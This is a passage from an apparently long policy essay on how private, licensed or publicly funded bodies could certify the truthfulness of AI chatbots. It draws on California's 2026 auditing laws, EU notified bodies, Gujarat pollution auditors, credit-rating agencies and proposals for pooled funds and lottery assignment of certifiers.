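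The notes that pass seem to be good. In a 2024 *JAMA* study, researchers judged about 97 percent of 205 notes on Covid vaccines entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas studied 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90 percent never became public, many because too few people had rated them. Notes published in 2025 took an average of 14 days to appear, down from 100 days or more in 2022, but most people who will ever see a post have seen it by then.

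A two-week delay would not be a serious problem for a certifier preparing an answer key months ahead, but it would rule the method out for an adjudicator dealing with a dangerous answer that a chatbot was still giving. The low coverage is a problem for both.

A certifier could use the same model to sort its test questions. A question would count towards the score if graders who usually disagree accepted the same reference answer, and the rest would go on the separate disputed list. This would not catch a myth that both camps believe. A camp could also get an inconvenient fact, such as the safety of a vaccine, reclassified as disputed by refusing to agree. Graders who reject an answer should therefore have to cite evidence, and subject experts should decide whether it is good enough to reopen the question.

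### Rival certifiers with different outlooks

If one body cannot satisfy everyone, several could compete. A conservative foundation, a progressive one and a scientific academy might each run a certifier, and users would choose whose mark to trust. Evans and colleagues thought that several evaluation bodies might protect against capture, but accepted that having more of them raises the chance that somebody captures at least one.

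Suppose each certifier has a 30 percent chance of being captured by a company or faction. With a single certifier, users have a 30 percent chance of having no honest one. With three independent certifiers, the chance that at least one is captured rises to about 66 percent, but the chance that all three are captured falls below 3 percent. Competition therefore looks bad to people who worry about any captured certifier misleading its followers, and good to people who mainly want an honest one to exist. The calculation assumes that the captures are unrelated, which would not hold if one government put pressure on all three.

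Users would sort themselves into the separate camps that critics of this idea fear, without anyone forcing them. Developers would tune a model for each large camp, and people would pick the one that agreed with them. The many people who don't fully agree with any camp would have to use a model slanted toward someone else's views. An official-looking mark would also make a false belief harder to correct.

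Supporters can reply that most questions people ask an AI system have nothing to do with politics, and that a progressive and a conservative certifier should agree on a chemistry answer or a train timetable. This is true, but a certifier could still do a lot of harm by protecting its side's beliefs on a few subjects, and its many correct verdicts on chemistry would help people trust it.

Two rules would keep most of the benefit of competition. Every certifier would have to test systems on a common set of questions about settled matters and publish the results, so that a certifier with strange standards would stand out. Every certifier would also have to ask each system the same factual questions from accounts that state different political views. A system that gave conservatives one unemployment figure and progressives another would then fail every certifier's test.

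## Private certifiers licensed by government

Competing certifiers would be easier to control if they needed licences that the government could revoke. Under this model, the government decides what AI systems must achieve, and private bodies compete to check whether they do. Several American legislatures considered the idea in 2026, and the European Union has long used licensed private bodies to check medical devices and machinery.

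### Regulatory markets

The best-known version comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic. They outlined it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as fair hiring into tests for an AI system. Industry standards bodies have the skill, but if they write the tests, unelected people decide questions of value.

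The proposed scheme works in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, which may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each AI company must hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The government audits the outcomes and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

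Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because every licence would require the same outcome. This works only if the government can measure the outcome itself. With self-driving cars, the police record crashes whatever the private regulator reports. Nobody keeps a similar count of AI falsehoods, so a lax truthfulness certifier could look as good as a strict one until somebody repeated its tests.

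The democratic argument for the scheme only partly applies to truthfulness. An elected government can reasonably decide how many errors are tolerable and whether errors about medicine matter more than errors about football, but it has no special authority on whether a vaccine causes autism. A government could set the maximum error rate and let others write the answer key, but its auditors would then have to accept a key they hadn't written.

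Hadfield and Clark also show how licensing could begin before anyone agrees on a numerical standard. In their example, a government wants companies to test whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. An expert group licenses testing companies whose work justifies "high confidence" that a model is safe in this respect, and makes the requirement more specific as it learns more. A similar group could license the first truthfulness certifiers, though whoever appointed its members would gain some influence over the results.

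Hadfield and Clark concede that competition may fail if a field has only two or three AI companies. General-purpose chatbots have more developers than that, but the market for certifying them would still be small. On the assumptions used earlier, ten developers would buy $12 million of expert ratings a year. If three certifiers split that business equally, a certifier that lost one client would lose about 30 percent of its income, so it would find it hard to fail anyone. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might cap each regulator's market share. A cap would keep more certifiers in business, but each would depend even more on its few clients unless somebody else assigned clients to certifiers.

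Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes no corporate donations, promotes a version built around independent verification organizations (IVOs). In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets the outcomes and licensed IVOs verify them, but AI companies would take part voluntarily, to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". This differs greatly from Hadfield and Clark's model, in which companies have to buy the service. A developer that expected to fail a voluntary test would stay away, so the rewards for passing would need to be large.

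### What California enacted

California came closest to adopting Fathom's model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs.

Individuals, partnerships, universities, nonprofits and companies can apply if they audit AI for others. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

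An IVO may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. This bars companies from paying for a favorable result, but an IVO would still want their repeat business.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and they have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, reports or disclosures
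- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

A truthfulness certifier that leaked its secret questions could lose its designation under the last of these grounds. Approving systems that turn out badly is not on the list, so to revoke an IVO's designation for that, the agency would have to treat it as incompetence. The original 2025 bill would have let the state remove a certifier because a system it had certified caused significant harm.

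Every year an IVO must report its methods and any relevant changes to its governance or funding. It doesn't have to report how many systems it assessed or how many failed, the figures that would best reveal a lenient certifier.

No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria does not mean the state recommends or endorses any AI system. A developer could therefore advertise that a state-designated organisation had assessed its model, but it couldn't honestly claim that California had approved it.

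The law also lacks the central part of a regulatory market, which is a set of outcomes chosen by the state. The bill would originally have created a commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced safety" standard, but amendments on 24 August removed all three, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association that opposed the bill. Unless the agency's rules prevent it, two IVOs could assess the same model against different benchmarks and reach opposite conclusions. If they were certifying truthfulness, one might ask easy trivia questions and the other questions about tax treaties.

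### The legal shield that California dropped

The original bill offered developers a much bigger reward. California's attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and a certificate would have protected a system's developer from claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity". Its example was a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway, and one of them killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

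The committee's analysis also warned that certifiers might compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, the sponsor, had told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. That is a good reason to have someone else write the admission criteria, though it doesn't make Fathom's proposal wrong.

In response, Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. Courts would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had been careful unless the injured person produced evidence otherwise. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later rewrite dropped the presumption too. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

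The change matters because the presumption was probably the strongest reason for a developer to volunteer for certification, and it was also a reason to look for an easy certifier. If a certificate would save a developer $20 million in expected legal costs, a $300,000 testing bill would be small by comparison, and the developer would gladly pay more to a certifier that was more likely to pass it. Without the presumption, a certificate is worth only what buyers, insurers and courts think it is worth, and they have some reason to care how strict the test was.

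A truthfulness certificate would be a particularly poor basis for a legal shield because it describes an average. A good score on 5,000 statements is almost no evidence of how carefully the developer handled the one drug dose that hurt a patient. A court would learn more from the system's error rate on drug doses and from evidence about whether the developer already knew of the mistake.

### A register of auditors

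Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering.

Registered auditors can't assess their own work or take on an audit if a financial or business tie would impair their objectivity. They can't assign anyone to an audit who worked on the same matter for the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks these rules, but must first give it a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general.

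Legislators weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could approve a company's system and then immediately go to work there.

The register might not cover truthfulness certifiers. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Unless a state law required AI systems to be truthful, a firm could apparently sell truthfulness certificates in California without registering.

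The Business Software Alliance objected to an earlier version of AB 1405 because AI auditing was immature and global standards were still developing. In its letter on SB 813, the group complained that the bill set few minimum qualifications for IVOs. Applicants don't have to show a record of successful assessments, hold a recognised accreditation or have anyone independently validate their methods. The group also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy voluntary audits because courts could consider them.

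The complaint about qualifications is convincing, since a state designation will impress buyers whether or not the state endorses anything. The association's preferred alternatives are less convincing, because companies would assess their own risks and the impact of their products, and buyers would have to rely on the developer's word. The industry was also divided. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI, a member of the association, supported both bills.

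### Compulsory audits

Unlike California, Illinois requires major developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The bill sent to him applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

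Auditors receive all the material they reasonably need. They report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, state officials can read it, and the developer publishes a summary. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but business groups told California's legislature that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards and was "virtually non-existent" as a field. These groups had an interest in saying so, but evaluators make similar complaints.

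At the federal level, the June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would let CAISI license IVOs and would require large developers to hire one twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. CAISI would also set the IVOs' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and refer serious problems to the attorney general. Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed verifiers, but the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues point out, so it has the same gap as California's law.

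### From safety to truthfulness

These measures concern safety or compliance with the law. A developer could follow its plan for preventing catastrophes while its model cited court cases that don't exist. SB 813 would probably allow an IVO to propose a truthfulness benchmark, since the bill refers broadly to the "risks posed by an AI system". But a licensed truthfulness scheme would need rules that none of these measures provides.

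| Part of the scheme | What the American measures mostly provide | What truthfulness would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Compliance with safety duties, or no state outcome at all | A maximum rate of negligent falsehoods in each certified field |
| Expertise | Auditing and technical skill | Specialists in each field as well |
| Evidence | Documents, internal controls and interviews | Answers to secret questions, and logs of real use |
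| Timing | Once or twice a year, or whenever a company chooses | A new test after each significant change to the system |
| Published result | A summary, or a description of methods | The error rate, and whether the system passed |

The expertise requirement could limit the number of certifiers more than any other requirement. Opponents of California's proposed commission complained that seven people couldn't understand AI in health care, finance, transport and everything else. A truthfulness certifier would have the same problem in 50 fields. A government could license certifiers by field, so that a medical body tested answers about drugs and a legal one tested answers about statutes. Each would need fewer experts, and a scandal at one wouldn't discredit the rest. But developers would have to deal with more certifiers, and each certificate would have to name its field prominently.

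The licence should also require certifiers to use an answer key that neither they nor the government can edit. If certifiers wrote their own, they could compete by choosing easier questions, and the official maximum would mean something different for each certifier.

### European practice

The European Union calls its licensed private inspectors notified bodies. A national authority checks that they are competent and independent, then designates them to assess certain products before sale. Under the EU's AI Act, developers assess most high-risk AI systems themselves. They need a notified body mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already require outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

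The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and requires their developers to declare that accuracy. In practice this means accuracy at a defined task, such as finding tumours on a scan. A notified body can compare such a system's results with confirmed diagnoses. A general chatbot has no such defined task, and no notified body checks its answers on history or tax.

The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign it. In many cases, the code calls for independent outside evaluators who know the risk in question, have experience testing models and keep information secure. A developer can go without one if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. That exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer with high standards for evaluators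 could end up with no outside evaluation.

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to raise the quality of AI auditing: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It favoured starting with the professionals, because the other two options depend more on technical standards that are still immature. The roadmap also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

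A truthfulness certifier could follow this order fairly easily. Doctors, pharmacists and lawyers already belong to professions that can discipline them, so a certifier could recruit its medical and legal raters from existing registers. The engineers who run the model and draw the samples have no equivalent, so a register might help most with them. But good professionals can still work for a firm that needs to please its clients, so registration can't replace supervision of the firm.

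### Breast implants and surprise visits

TÜV Rheinland, a descendant of Germany's boiler associations, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had given PIP implants to several hundred thousand women around the world.

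In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

The governments that wrote such undemanding rules share some of the blame. A certifier that does more than its licence requires raises its own costs and annoys its clients, so few will do so for long. The EU has since required surprise audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. A truthfulness licence should likewise require certifiers to question the public version of a system through anonymous accounts.

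### Boeing and the cost of checking

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to aircraft manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 staff could act on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

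A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA. It also cited an internal 2016 survey in which 39 percent of the responding Boeing staff who did the FAA's work reported undue pressure. Congress tightened the FAA's control over these employees in 2020. An IVO would be more independent than those employees because it wouldn't belong to the company it assessed. But a supervising agency with one employee for every 33 inspectors would struggle to notice problems under either arrangement, and CAISI would have a similar staff shortage on its present budget.

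A truthfulness supervisor could manage with fewer people because it could check a certifier by sampling. Suppose a certifier has passed ten systems under a limit of 1 percent. The supervisor asks each system 500 new questions and has independent experts rate the 5,000 answers, which would cost about $300,000 on the earlier assumptions. The experts should find about 50 negligent falsehoods if all ten systems were exactly at the limit, and about 100 if the certifier had been lenient and the true average was 2 percent. Mistakes by the experts would add about 35 to both figures, but the difference would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

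With only 500 answers from each system, the check couldn't reliably show which of the ten should have failed, but it would show that the certifier's standards had slipped, which is the supervisor's main concern. Checking a whole certifier would therefore cost about as much as certifying one system, provided the supervisor had its own access to the systems and a fresh set of questions.

### New York's missing audits

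Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

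Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, and New York's state comptroller reported in 2025 that the responsible city agency had received only two in about two years. Rejected job applicants seldom know that software played a part, so few know to complain. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

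Chatbot users are in much the same position, because people who recognise a false answer usually didn't need to ask the question. California's register has this weakness too, since AB 1405 ties the agency's investigations to reports of misconduct. A truthfulness law should therefore give its supervisor a budget for checks that nobody has requested. If certification were compulsory, the law should also define which systems it covers by a measure outsiders can estimate, such as the number of users. The supervisor should then list those systems and their certificate status publicly, so that anyone can see when a certificate is missing.

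## Who pays the certifier and who assigns it

A licence can set out a certifier's duties, but the developer usually chooses and pays the certifier. A nonprofit that depends on developers' fees has much the same reason to please them as a company does, so who chooses and pays the certifier can matter as much as what type of institution it is.

The White House has so far left developers to choose and pay their own auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with it in September 2026, and each has now agreed to hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence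 requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could apparently hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to assess them. Desai runs an audit firm that would probably gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but the criticism is fair.

### When leniency pays

Suppose a certifier finds that a system has failed its test and considers passing it anyway. Let B be the profit the certifier would lose if the developer took its business elsewhere. Let p be the chance that somebody exposes the false pass, and L what exposure would cost the certifier in fines, lawsuits and lost clients. A certifier that cares only about money will pass the bad system if:

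B > p × L

Suppose a developer buys four tests a year at $300,000 each and the certifier keeps 5 percent as profit. Over five years, the certifier earns $300,000 in profit from that client. If leniency has a 5 percent chance of being exposed and exposure would cost the certifier $2 million, the expected loss is only $100,000, so leniency is profitable. If repeat checks raise the chance to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to $400,000 and leniency is no longer profitable. The break-even point is a 15 percent chance of exposure.

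A scheme can also reduce B. If a lottery assigns certifiers to developers, a developer can't reward its certifier with more work or punish it by taking work away, so B falls close to zero. B stays above zero if the developer can offer something else, such as a job or a consulting contract. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A lottery therefore needs a rule that bans certifiers from doing other paid work for developers.

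Assigning certifiers by lottery doesn't stop them from cutting corners. Suppose a certifier could save $240,000 on a test by inventing most of the expert ratings. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss is $100,000, so cheating is profitable even if the certifier gains nothing by pleasing the developer. A 20 percent chance would raise the expected loss to $400,000 and make cheating unprofitable. California's rule that fees can't depend on the result wouldn't prevent a certifier from cheating to save money or to please the developer.

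The model leaves out the many certifiers who would refuse to lie however well it paid. It still suggests that truthfulness certifiers need more supervision than most inspectors, because false answers are easy to miss and p would be low if nobody repeated the tests.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from a field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported their measurements to the regulator.

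Under rules that seemed strict, the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

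The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
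- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system to check the auditors' honesty. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit.

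Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so better firms replacing worse ones can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

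Duflo and colleagues tested the four measures as a package because their sample was too small to test them separately, so it is not known how much each contributed. There is some weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent surprise check. The researchers also argue that the measures depend on one another. For example, higher pay without checks would give an auditor more money for the same invented readings.

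The experiment supports random assignment, central payment and repeat checks for truthfulness certifiers, but the bonus would need to change. It should depend on the certifier's overall error rate, because honest experts can disagree about a statement and a bonus for matching individual verdicts would encourage raters to guess what others will say. Honest reports would change developers' behaviour only if developers, like the dirtiest plants, also faced a real penalty, such as losing government contracts.

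Repeating a fifth of the tests would be affordable. A scheme that tested forty systems a year would retest eight, adding $2.4 million to the original $12 million cost of expert ratings. The same money would buy a smaller check of 1,000 statements from every system, which would expose a wildly false report but could easily miss one that slightly overstated a system's truthfulness.

### Who pays for bond ratings

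A private inspector can charge either the people who rely on its inspections or the companies it inspects. Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have done both. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, but rose to match them after S&P began charging them too. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had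 more to gain from a better rating. This fits the model, since B was larger for those issuers.

But higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. S&P may therefore have been too harsh before 1974. Both studies found that payment changed the ratings, but they differ on whether it made them worse.

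Charging the users of a certificate would not guarantee honesty either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which investors' preferences biased participants' ratings, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors. A hospital that had spent two years installing a chatbot would similarly want the chatbot to keep its certificate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business from issuers, but doubts that removing this incentive alone would make ratings accurate. The Gujarat reform would partly answer this objection, because it included a bonus for accuracy as well as a new way to pay.

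Competition between rating agencies may make their ratings worse. Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study S&P and Moody's. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less well. In one of their estimates, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated safe, but where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

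Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring, so the agencies had less reason to protect it. In the model, this means a smaller L. Competition may also increase the pressure to keep clients, because a dissatisfied client can go elsewhere. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, quotes a similar concern about AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that AI companies may be reluctant to keep auditors that are truly independent and rigorous.

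*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes the Fitch result. It found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied ratings of governments' debt between 2000 and 2016. It found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Competition among truthfulness certifiers might therefore be harmless under close supervision, but assigning certifiers by lottery would be safer because they could not win business by being lenient.

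### Where the money could come from

Certification can draw on several sources of money, and each creates a different kind of dependence.

| Source | Advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers pay certifiers they choose | Needs no new law or institution | Certifiers want repeat business |
| General taxes | No client to please | A government can cut the budget after an awkward verdict |
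| Compulsory levy on developers | Income can grow with the industry | Needs a statute, and developers will lobby over the rate |
| User fees to a public certifier | The developer owes the fee even if it fails | The industry may gain influence when the fees come up for renewal |
| Philanthropy | Can start quickly | Donors can leave, or may own shares in AI companies |
| Insurers | They lose money when a certified system causes an insured loss | They have little reason to test for harms nobody claims for |
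| Pooled fund | No developer can cut off its own certifier | Developers can put pressure on the fund together |

Whoever runs the scheme should set the certifier's fee. Market prices are a poor guide to what certification should cost, as the cheap audits in Gujarat show. If honest expert ratings cost $300,000, a certifier that offers the whole test for $100,000 is probably skipping some of the work, and a developer that only wants a certificate has no reason to object.

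The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies user fees since 1992. A company generally pays for the review of a new drug whether or not the FDA approves it, and can't take its application to another US regulator. A single company can therefore put little financial pressure on the agency. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA first negotiates the terms, including review deadlines, with the industry. A truthfulness certifier funded the same way might promise AI companies faster tests to get its fees renewed.

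### The pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay a small share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 percent, into a common fund. They put each top company's capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million a year, roughly what large American companies pay to have their accounts audited. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund.

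The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, take advice from industry and civil society, and set rules on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated against them would face sanctions.

These contributions are meant for severe risks, and truthfulness testing would need much less money. If ten developers spent an average of $50 billion each, a rate of 0.0024 percent would raise the $12 million needed for expert ratings. That is about a twentieth of the proposed rate. Even with repeat checks, engineers and lawyers, the total would probably be a small fraction of the proposed fund.

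Capital spending is an awkward measure, though, because a developer that rents computing from a cloud provider may have much less of it than one that owns its data centres, even if the two train equally powerful models. Revenue from AI products or total spending on computing would be fairer, but companies that sell many products could still argue about which revenue counts as AI revenue.

### The clearinghouse

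In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose giving a similar job to a new federal body. The clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, decide which auditor examines which developer, and help new auditing firms enter the market. Garcia and Siegel Singh want government to supervise private auditors because they think recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies.

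The proposal combines central payment and assignment, two of the measures in the Gujarat reform. Its weakest feature is the opt-in fee, because a developer that had just failed could leave. The clearinghouse would then have to keep developers happy, so the conflict of interest would move from the auditor to the clearinghouse. Requiring developers to join for at least five years would help, as would a rule that government agencies buy only from members.

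The body that assigns certifiers should also decide what they test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. If developers chose which product and subjects are tested, they could get a flattering certificate even from a strict certifier picked by lottery.

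### Would a lottery waste expertise?

Developers could reasonably object that a randomly chosen certifier may not understand their system. A tester needs time to learn how a model's search tool works or which settings the developer's customers use, and changing certifiers for every test would waste that knowledge. Safety evaluators make a similar argument for working inside a company for long periods.

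Fixed terms would solve most of this problem. A lottery could assign a certifier to a developer for three years, or twelve tests at four a year. Neither side could end the term early or renew it. The certifier would have time to learn the system, but B would stay close to zero because a lenient verdict couldn't extend the relationship. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors have a lot to learn about a client.

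Koivula and Tlaie likewise want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must. A new certifier may also discover what the last one missed or concealed. But rotation isn't enough by itself. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit too, and it failed badly, probably in part because the plants chose the replacements.

The lottery should include only certifiers qualified in the relevant field. A lottery is still possible if only two firms can test answers about drug interactions, but if there is only one, the scheme has to rely on repeat checks. A developer should be able to reject a certifier that has a conflict of interest, such as being partly owned by a competitor, but it should have to publish its reasons. Otherwise developers could reject strict certifiers until the lottery assigned them a lenient one.

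### Could someone capture the pool?

A single fund would also be an attractive target for capture. If developers pay for it voluntarily, several of them could threaten to leave unless its managers removed a certifier they disliked. If the fund is public, a government could replace its director to get a certifier removed. Under developer-pays, a captured certifier damages only the certificates it issues, while a captured fund could damage all of them.

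When developers pay their own certifiers, each developer can influence its certifier without persuading anyone else. Several companies would have to cooperate to put the same pressure on a shared fund, and they would be more likely to get caught. A fund can also have protections that a small certifier can't. A law could set contributions by formula, so that no company could reduce its payment after a bad result. A reserve of $24 million would cover two years of expert ratings if payments stopped.

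The fund's managers should have as little discretion as possible. They could assign certifiers by a public draw from a published list, so outsiders could confirm that nobody had steered a lenient firm towards a favoured developer. A captured fund could still manipulate the list, so another body should decide who is on it.

The money for repeat checks should come from a separate source, such as a government institute's budget or a foundation. If the same managers controlled both budgets, they could protect lenient certifiers by cutting the checks, which would lower p without changing any published rule. Checkers could also become too friendly with the certifiers whose tests they repeat. Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers might begin to collude with auditors if a scheme ran longer than their two-year experiment, so a truthfulness scheme should choose its checkers by lottery too.

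## National certificates, mutual recognition and international bodies

Developers sell the same chatbot in dozens of countries, but a certifier's licence or a testing fund usually covers only one country. If every country ran its own truthfulness scheme, each could test the local facts people ask about, such as pension rules, in the language they use. But certifiers would repeat much of one another's work, and every government could write its own version of disputed facts into the test. A single world body would avoid the repetition, but its members would have to agree on the answers.

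### A question about a border

Suppose countries A and B both claim a valley that A's army has held for thirty years, and people in both countries ask the same AI assistant which country the valley belongs to. A careful answer would be that A controls the valley, both countries claim it, and no international court has ruled on the dispute.

If countries A and B both claim a valley and issue separate national certificates, each country's answer key will list the valley as its own. A model that says ownership is disputed will be marked wrong in both. One wrong answer in a test of 5,000 statements adds only 0.02 percentage points to the error rate, so a developer would rarely lose its certificate over it. But a government that cared about the valley could make its own answer a condition of certification. The developer would then probably sell two contradictory versions, both certified as truthful.

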